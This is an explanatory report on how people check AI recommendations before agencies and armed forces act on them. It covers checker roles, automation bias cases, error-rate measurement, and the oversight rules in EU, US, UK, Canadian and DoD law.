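# Human Checking of AI Recommendations in Government and Defence: Duties, Qualifications and Evidence

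## What a checker of AI recommendations does, and how this differs from supervision

In human checking of AI recommendations, a person examines an AI system's output before an organisation acts on it. Public agencies use it when software flags a benefit claim as suspicious or matches a face to a police photograph, and armed forces use it when software proposes a target or an order for spare parts. The checker is the person the organisation assigns to examine individual recommendations, whatever their job title. The approving authority is the official or commander who makes the decision and is accountable for it. Sometimes one person does both jobs.

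Checking is one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. EU law requires oversight of "high-risk AI", and US federal policy requires it for "high-impact AI".

### Recommendations and decision-support systems

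An AI recommendation is an output, such as a score, match, flag, draft or proposed action, that a person considers before making a decision. A decision-support system is software that produces recommendations and leaves the decision to a person.

A benefits agency might use software that compares the income each claimant declared with payroll records and gives every claim a risk score. If a claim scores high, the software adds it to a caseworker's list, and that flag is the recommendation. The payments continue until the caseworker decides whether to open an inquiry. A battalion might use software that combines vehicle mileage, past breakdowns and stock levels to forecast that it will need fourteen gearboxes over the next quarter. A supply officer decides whether to order them.

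Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the gearbox example, the prediction is that fourteen will fail, and the recommendation is to order fourteen. The officer makes the decision by signing, and the shipment is its execution. The checker works between the recommendation and the signature.

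In practice, the difference between checking and supervision can disappear. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

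### The three questions and the possible results

A checker asks whether the data behind the recommendation are sound, what information about the case was unavailable to the system, and whether following the recommendation serves the organisation's purpose.

In the data-quality check, the checker assesses whether the inputs are correct, current, complete and about the right person or object. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, lists similar factors for whole datasets in its 2020 governance framework, including accuracy, completeness, the credibility of the source, how recent the data are, and how intact they remain after being joined from several sources. A checker applies these factors to one record. Joined data need particular scrutiny in fraud work, because a bad match can attach one person's wages to the claim of someone with the same name.

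How far this check can go depends on the kind of output. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, argues that data provenance, data quality and validation are reasonable grounds for trust when a system describes the present state of maintenance or logistics. They help least when the output concerns the future. The gearbox forecast involves both the present and the future. Someone can count the stock and read the mileage today, but nobody can confirm the fourteen predicted failures until the quarter is over. Even then, a forecast that proved wrong may have been the best one available.

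In a context check, the checker looks for relevant facts that the system could not take into account. The claimant may have phoned last week to report a new job, and the note may be in a free-text field that the software does not process. The battalion may be about to hand a third of its vehicles to another unit. The EDPS argues that a welfare-eligibility system should itself alert a person when income records conflict or hardship is undocumented, but warns against assuming that it will, because systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence.

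Mission fit covers purpose, authority and approved use. If an agency approved its fraud score for choosing which claims to review, a caseworker who suspends a payment because of the score has gone beyond that use, even if the score is right. A parts forecast that minimises storage costs may be accurate but still wrong for a unit whose commander wants vehicles ready whatever the storage cost.

The check can end in five ways:

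- **Accept:** the recommendation goes forward unchanged.
- **Amend:** the checker corrects it, for instance by cutting the order from fourteen gearboxes to nine because of the vehicle transfer.
- **Reject:** the checker stops it and records why.
- **Send back:** the checker returns it for better inputs and a fresh run.
- **Escalate:** the checker passes it to someone with more authority or knowledge.

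Checking works only if the checker has the power to use all five. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

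### Checking compared with supervision, monitoring, testing and audit

A supervisor in the ordinary sense is responsible for a person's work, such as a caseworker's conduct and output over months, and can retrain or reassign that person. A checker is responsible for judging whether a particular AI recommendation, such as a flag on a claim, deserves action at the time. The two roles are easy to confuse because the same manager may do both, and because people often say "supervising" an AI system when they mean monitoring its overall performance.

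Gaube and colleagues divide oversight more cleanly, into three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic oversight examines aggregate behaviour and leads to recalibration, redesign or retraining, while compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time), and a compliance officer can order retraining. The table adds other roles that a public agency or military staff must keep separate.

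| Role | What the person examines | When | Power | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | One recommendation and the case behind it | Before anyone acts on it | Accept, amend, reject, send back, escalate | A wrong recommendation passes, or the checker stops a right one |
| Line supervisor | People and their work over time | Continuously, with periodic reviews | Instruct, train, reassign, discipline | Poor work continues and nobody corrects it |
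| System monitor | Error rates, drift and patterns across many cases | During operation, often over days or weeks | Recalibrate, restrict or suspend the system, or have it retrained | Accuracy falls, or one group fares worse, and nobody notices |
| Pre-deployment tester | The system, on test cases | Before operational use | Clear, limit or block its release | The system breaks down in conditions the tests left out |
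| Auditor | Records of past decisions | Afterwards | Report findings and demand corrections | The same errors recur, or nobody can reconstruct who decided what |
| Approving authority | The proposed action and the checker's result | At the moment of decision | Authorise or refuse | The authority approves an action it cannot justify |

These roles cannot replace one another. A checker who sees forty flags a day may find each one plausible and never learn that the software flags one nationality twice as often as the rest, because that pattern shows only in the aggregate. A monitor, even with an excellent dashboard, does not stop errors in individual cases, such as a letter going to the wrong house.

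Gaube and colleagues define these as roles rather than individuals because one person can hold several of them. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. Commanders' trouble is usually distance from the evidence, and they may have to approve recommendations without a checker. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI-derived target recommendations and must take responsibility for them, despite having neither built nor reviewed them.

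### In, on and over the loop

Much of the literature describes human involvement by its position relative to a "loop", meaning the decision process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use "loop" interchangeably with "algorithmic decision-making".

*Key terms*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gives the usual government definitions. A human in the loop reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. A human on the loop supervises a system that operates autonomously and intervenes when needed. When the human is out of the loop, the system decides without human interaction.

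"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The PDPC treats it as a synonym for "on the loop", while Serco's company glossary entry, *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, uses it only for the person who sets the framework within which the system operates. Serco's sense is more useful because "on the loop" already covers live supervision. Serco's sense is also close to what Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call anticipatory control, in which a person sets limits and authorisations beforehand and revises them from experience.

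Baum and Laux also provide a practical test for the other two terms, based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate, and in the loop, if no decision results, but a switch, and on the loop, if the process continues anyway. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if an inquiry opens only after they sign, but on the loop if a warning letter goes out after 48 hours unless they cancel it, even if the screen looks identical in both cases. By this test, a checker whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the signature has become.

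The US Army's Patriot missile system illustrates the difference between checking and supervision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a person must order each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets set parameters unless a person halts it.

A checker's position in the decision process is a poor guide to the quality of their judgement. Breaking Defense (2026) observes that there is no clear standard for how much involvement human overseers need to be adequately informed. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds that early AI decision-support systems in military intelligence and surveillance narrowed the options people perceived before any human review began. The paper gives no figures, but this is plausible because a checker can reject only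 the options the software presents and may never think of the ones it left out.

### Errors of reliance and how to count them

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

The Patriot missile system is a standard case of an error of commission. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which began with misclassified coalition aircraft and killed three people. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human operator had confirmed the engagement. They attribute these confirmations to Army guidance that favoured automatic operation, rote training, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf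 War.

An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. Stein, who writes on AI in safety and regulatory review, describes reviewers who take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may only reflect the limits of what the system can detect. In a benefits agency, a caseworker would make this error by approving an obviously inconsistent claim because it carried no flag.

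Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject automated advice that is right or better than their own judgement. For example, a supply officer might halve every forecast because one was badly wrong last year. Kahn and colleagues offer the USS Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. In 1988 the ship's AEGIS system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The example is imperfect because the crew were fighting other ships at the time and seem to have missed the information rather than considered and rejected it.

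Two rates measure a checker's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the checker stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the checker stops. Suppose the agency's software raises 1,000 fraud flags, of which 100 are wrong. A checker who stops 60 of the 100 wrong flags has a catch rate of 60%. If the checker also stops 45 of the 900 correct flags, the false rejection rate is 5%. Stopping these 105 flags cuts the share of wrong flags among those that go forward from 10% to about 4.5% (40 of 895).

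Neither the share of errors a checker catches nor the share of good recommendations they stop means much without the other. A checker who rejects everything catches every error but also stops every good recommendation. One who decides at random catches about half of the errors and stops about half of the good recommendations. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, because the checker's screen may not have shown the cue that would have revealed the error. Both rates cover only the recommendations a checker sees, so if unflagged claims never reach the checker, errors of omission are not counted.

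In live work nobody knows which 100 flags are wrong. To measure the catch rate anyway, organisations can place recommendations they know to be wrong, called seeded errors, among real ones.

### A separate post or an added duty

Some jobs are dedicated to checking, most visibly in biometrics. Ideal Innovations' *Biometric Examiner Opportunity* (2025) is a contractor's advertisement for work on the US Defense Department's biometric database. The examiner works through a queue of transactions that need human resolution, compares prints, faces or irises on screen with the candidates the database returns, and either rules out the candidates or makes a positive identification. Examiners must pass a proficiency test before they start and periodically afterwards. Another job, advertised on ClearanceJobs, includes "verification of system-generated candidate lists" from facial recognition, with each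 result recorded as a hit or no hit.

Official job descriptions show much the same work in state government. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *Biometrics Analyst* compares candidate matches from identification systems, keeps records accurate and testifies in court on fingerprint identifications. A position description from the Michigan Civil Service Commission makes one employee responsible for both facial recognition requests and quality control of the images and metadata entering a state system. The FBI's *Biometric Images Examiner* (2026) vacancy covers analysis and comparison of fingerprints, palm prints and facial images, but it is weaker evidence because it does not specify that an automated search supplies them. All these titles refer to the material or the discipline rather than to AI, so a search for "AI checker" posts would miss them.

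Elsewhere, the duty seems to fall mostly on existing staff. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that domain experts typically take the oversight role as their work shifts from performing a task to overseeing a system that performs it. The alternative is to use specialists in detecting AI failures. For caseworkers, intelligence analysts and staff officers, the evidence is indirect because it comes from accounts of people using particular systems, such as the Durham officers with their risk tool and the Patriot crews, rather than from job descriptions that assign the duty.

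The biometric examiner has a queue, a defined set of results and a recurring test, but a caseworker who is given a risk score on screen may have none of these unless whoever sets up the role adds them. Faas and colleagues saw a similar problem on a small scale when they gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. The experts wanted, among other things, a clear account of their task and responsibilities.

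## Finding out what the law requires of a civil agency

A civil agency that acts on AI recommendations usually has to follow both AI-specific rules, which apply to certain uses of the software, and data-protection law, which applies to decisions about people whatever technology is used. A single fraud flag can fall under both. A real human check can take a decision out of the strictest part of data-protection law, but it does not exempt the system from the AI-specific rules in the EU, the United States or Canada, because those also cover systems that only advise.

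### Does the use fall in a regulated category?

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties only to high-risk AI. The uses it lists as high-risk include recruitment, law enforcement, and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The fraud score in the benefits example would probably count as high-risk, because the entry on benefits also covers decisions to reduce or reclaim them. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.

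These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028. An EU agency that sets up a checking role now is preparing for the AI Act, but it must already comply with data-protection law.

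*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, sets the rules for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, decisions on benefits and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a particular system with such a use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

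Human oversight does not change this classification, but the meaning of "principal basis" can be disputed. The benefits agency could argue that it stops payments because of what a caseworker's inquiry finds, and that the score only determines which claims the caseworker opens. Whether that is true depends on how often the inquiry's findings differ from the score.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its high-impact rules, although the Department of Defense is otherwise a covered agency. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies had until April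 2026 to document compliance, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply and has no waiver. These rules matter a good deal at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment, according to FedScoop.

Canada's rules are broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, whether or not it uses AI, that makes or assists an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction, recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit, and summarising a client's file for the officer. The directive does not cover software that applies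 a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does apply to the Department of National Defence.

A Canadian department must then determine its system's impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that scores risk out of 169 points and converts the score into one of four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). It also scores the department's precautions and deducts 15% from the risk score if they earn at least 80% of the available points.

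A project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III. If it has strong precautions, the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, where the directive requires much less human involvement.

### Must a person check every case?

The AI Act does not generally require a person to look at each output, though Article 14 has a special rule for biometric identification. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. An agency might satisfy this by having someone watch the system and intervene in selected cases.

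M-25-21 similarly requires agencies to provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", while allowing for automatic safety mechanisms that have to act before a person could approve the action. Its requirements for what happens after a decision are more definite. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. That review can correct a wrongly stopped payment, but the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

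DHS goes further for some decisions. MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, reports that the department's revised Directive 139-08, issued in September 2026, still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil enforcement penalties or denials of government benefits.

The revision also narrows the general duty of oversight. The January 2025 version required oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final agency decisions. The new version requires it only for high-impact AI, a term whose definition refers to M-25-21. Oversight could therefore stop being mandatory for an AI-written case summary that contributes to a significant decision but is not a principal basis for it.

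DHS now specifies that using AI for support functions such as translation does not count as relying on AI alone. Under M-25-21, however, translation is presumed to be high-impact when it directly informs an agency decision. A machine translation of an applicant's statement could therefore need human oversight even though it does not fall under the DHS ban.

The ban on acting on AI output alone is weaker than it was, because the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions, after consulting other officials and documenting the technical and operational reasons. MeriTalk notes that a waiver cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy. M-25-21 therefore remains in force where it applies, but it contains no equivalent ban. A DHS checker should find out whether a waiver covers the system before assuming that the ban protects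 the people in the queue.

In Canada, the human involvement required depends on the impact level. Under the 2023 text of the directive, an agency may issue Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement. Levels III and IV require human intervention at specific points during the process, and a human must make the final decision. The project that dropped from 53% to 45% would therefore no longer need a human to make the final decision.

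The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability among the changes. The 2026 guidance on the assessment tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level, but a department should take the exact wording and section numbers from the amended directive.

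#### What data-protection law adds

For an EU agency, the strongest pressure to check individual cases comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If no exception applies, a person must take part in the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as "solely" automated if no human intervenes meaningfully, so a signature alone is not enough.

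A score can also be an automated decision in itself, even if a person takes the final step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in late 2023, according to Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a vendor's guide to identity checks. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the ruling depended on how strongly lenders drew on its scores. If caseworkers stop a payment almost every time the fraud score is high, a claimant could argue that the score was the decision and the caseworker merely carried it out.

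Regulators enforce the rule. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, without real human intervention. Dastra, a compliance company, reports that suspected fraud and low ratings had triggered the deactivations. Uber is a private company, but an agency that suspends benefits after a fraud alert affects a person's income in a comparable way.

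*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes how the UK moved away from the EU's approach, which bans significant solely automated decisions with some exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the UK has permitted them with safeguards. The UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An agency may make significant decisions this way if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request.

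The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data. A disability-benefit decision normally uses health data, so the agency cannot fully automate it without explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions. For an ordinary claim based on earnings, the agency can either have a person check every case before the decision or make a person available to claimants who object.

Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), British police can also leave out the usual safeguards where, for instance, informing a suspect would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person concerned may never know that this check took place.

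### How many people must check?

Only the AI Act requires more than one person to check a result, and only for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. This does not include a one-to-one check that a traveller matches their own passport. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's conclusion.

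The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because these are among the most likely public uses of the technology. A police force therefore has to check its national law before it plans a rota.

Another protection still applies when police search recorded material, such as last week's station footage, for a suspect's face. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. One duty is that police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the output of such a search. The rule does not specify how many people must check a match.

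For other high-stakes decisions, the best official advice is voluntary. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests that more than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. It also recommends a documented way to break ties between them.

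### What competence and powers must the checker have?

Article 14 of the AI Act lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give the people assigned to oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Applied to the benefits agency's fraud flags, they look like this:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The caseworker knows its capacities and limits, including that it does not read free-text notes, and can spot malfunctions.
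- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act stresses this for systems that, like the fraud score, provide recommendations for people to decide on.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 80 might mean that 80% of similar claims contain errors, or only that this claim ranks above most others.
- **Decide against the output.** The caseworker can choose not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its result in a particular case.
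- **Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The power to override lets the checker reject a recommendation and, in practice, amend it in most ways. It does not by itself give the checker a way to send a case back or escalate it, so the agency has to create those routes.

Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider, usually the supplier, builds the system and what measures it identifies for the user. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Buying a compliant system therefore does not settle the agency's own obligations. An override button is little use to a caseworker whose manager questions every override. The system's design also matters, because even an experienced caseworker cannot do much with a score that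 the screen does not explain.

American and Canadian rules concentrate on training. M-25-21 requires periodic training and assessment for operators, specific to the system and how they use it, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. A general course on AI would not meet this requirement. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, requirements increase with the impact level. Staff need documentation on the system's design at Level II, completed training courses at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. Meeting these requirements does not establish that a person can recognise a wrong recommendation. A later section covers how agencies can choose and qualify people who can.

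Data-protection regulators ask more about what the person does. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the EU's data-protection board as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. In more recent guidance, the ICO asks whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A caseworker who can only add a comment after the payment has stopped would fail this test.

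Under the Dutch authority's final guidance, assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). If a claimant phoned last week to report a new job, for example, someone has to read the call note. Caseworkers who see only the score and the payroll data that produced it cannot do what the authority expects, however well trained they are.

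### What must the agency do about data and records?

Where an agency controls the input data, Article 26 requires it to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This duty covers the data as a whole. The agency would have to deal with payroll records that leave out small employers if the omission made them unrepresentative, but a bad match in a single claimant's file could still go undetected. Canada's directive is closer to the checker's data-quality check, because it requires departments to validate that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. M-25-21 requires the agency to assess data quality before deployment, as part of an impact assessment that an independent reviewer examines and an official signs to accept the risk.

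The AI Act also requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short for a claimant who appeals in the eighth month. The logs may also lack the necessary information, because a system can record that a caseworker clicked "accept" without recording what the caseworker looked at or why. Police must document each use of biometric identification on recorded material in the relevant police file. Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must confirm that it is registered in the EU database, and they must not use it if it is not.

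The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override and auditing a sample of decision logs with different outcomes. The sample is important because override records cover only cases in which the checker disagreed with the system, so they would not reveal wrong flags that the checker accepted.

### What the texts leave undefined

The AI Act, M-25-21, Canada's directive and the EU and UK data-protection regimes set no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that a checker must catch. They also leave each agency to decide what oversight is "suitable", what competence is "necessary" and when involvement is "meaningful".

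British ministers can settle the last of these by regulation, since the law lets them specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance that will inform a statutory code of practice. In its impact assessment for the draft, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

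Which outputs a person checks can matter as much as that person's skill. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures, thresholds and implementation to providers and public bodies. Yorke also had eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yet a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a human would have flagged about 11 questions (0.9%) under one configuration and about 490 (41%) under another.

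Part of that gap comes from a crude method. The scores were not calibrated probabilities of being right, and in some configurations they came from before the model's final answer. But an agency could make the same mistake, and the documents do not consistently call for it to report how it decides what goes to review. Two agencies could both promise human review of uncertain cases while one reviews almost nothing.

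The EDPS checklist fills some of the gaps. It calls for a task description that explicitly mentions the power to override, a maximum workload for each shift, and an up-to-date list of the competences each role needs. The EDPS also holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until its faults are fixed. But it presents the checklist as a tool for self-assessment and leaves each institution to decide how many cases fill a shift and how many interventions are too many.

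The table compares the requirements. For data-protection law, the entries on qualification and override come from regulators' guidance.

| Rules | Trigger | Number of checkers | Qualification demanded | Power to override | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | A listed use (from 2 December 2027) or a covered product (from 2 August 2028) | Not specified | Competence, training and authority, with support | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | System logs for at least six months |
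| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | An identification on which the deployer would act | Two, unless law exempts a police, migration, border or asylum use | Competence, training and authority | As for other high-risk AI | System logs; also the police file for searches of recorded material |
| US M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Not specified | Periodic training and assessment, specific to the system | Human intervention, in a form the agency chooses | Impact assessment with signed risk acceptance; any waivers |
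| DHS Directive 139-08 | High-impact use; separate ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, benefit denials and some other actions | As M-25-21, where it applies | As M-25-21, where it applies | AI output alone cannot justify the banned actions, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver | As M-25-21, where it applies; reasons for any waiver |
| Canada's directive (2023 text for staffing) | System makes or assists an administrative decision | At least one at Levels III and IV | None at Level I, rising to recurring, verified training at Level IV | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Published impact assessment; documented decisions |
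| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Not specified | Competence to assess the recommendation | Authority to go against it | No specific record of the check |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not specified | Competence to alter the decision | Authority and discretion to alter it before it takes effect | No specific record of the check |

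## Finding out what human judgement a defence organisation must supply

Military work falls outside much of the civil law on AI. In the US armed forces, the main text on human judgement is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets a standard for weapons that can find, select or attack targets with some independence. It gives no procedure for checking an individual recommendation, and its plain wording does not cover software that only recommends targets.

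### The standard in Directive 3000.09

The department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The duty concerns design, so a weapon can meet the standard if it gives people a real opportunity to judge, even when nobody examines each target.

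How much a person decides depends on the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once it is activated. The directive permits both. With an autonomous weapon, the human judgement may come well before the attack, when a commander decides where to activate it and for how long. If the weapon cannot keep to the time and area the commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

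The directive does not require a person to approve every target, but a Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

Under the directive, a specific target group chosen by the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify because it is a class. If an operator authorises fire on any launcher of a certain type in a valley, and the weapon then finds and picks the launchers, the weapon is autonomous under the directive. The operator's earlier authorisation does not change this, because the weapon selected the targets.

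The directive binds every part of the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, but not allied forces or intelligence agencies outside it. Its duties fall on different people:

- **The military services** must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review that training periodically. Operators and commanders have to understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.
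- **Designers** must provide an interface that shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
- **Combatant commanders**, who run operations in a region or field, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval.
- **Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon** must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

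Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Those officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the human-judgement standard, but the three officials do not have to confirm that it does.

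### Software that recommends targets but fires nothing

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Its glossary includes recommending among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which may identify potential targets, cue them to an operator and prioritise those selected. But the definition does not make separate software with the same functions a weapon.

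The difference can be arbitrary in practice. An air-defence battery's own software ranks approaching aircraft, and the operator selects one to engage. The directive applies. At a brigade headquarters, separate software combines drone video with radio intercepts and lists twelve suspected rocket launchers. An officer picks four and passes them to an artillery unit, which fires ordinary shells. The software is not a weapon, and the directive also excludes unguided munitions, so nothing in this chain seems to fall under it. Yet the officer is making much the same kind of choice as the battery operator, perhaps with less direct evidence. (The gearbox forecast is a simpler case, because no weapon is involved at all.)

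However, the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, and a lawyer could use that definition to argue that software sending coordinates straight to a launcher is part of the weapon. The argument is weaker for software with a less direct link to the launcher, and much weaker for a planning tool that serves a whole headquarters.

Congress also seems to read the directive narrowly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. The new guidelines would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of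 the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and pointed to the AI decision support that planners had used in the war on Iran. The proposal is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out what a rule already implies, but together with the explicit exclusion it makes the narrow reading safer to plan on.

The headquarters officer must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which apply to AI capabilities generally, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A 2021 memo added six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring.

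The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI are less binding than a directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools to identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines' tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to discount. The division that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

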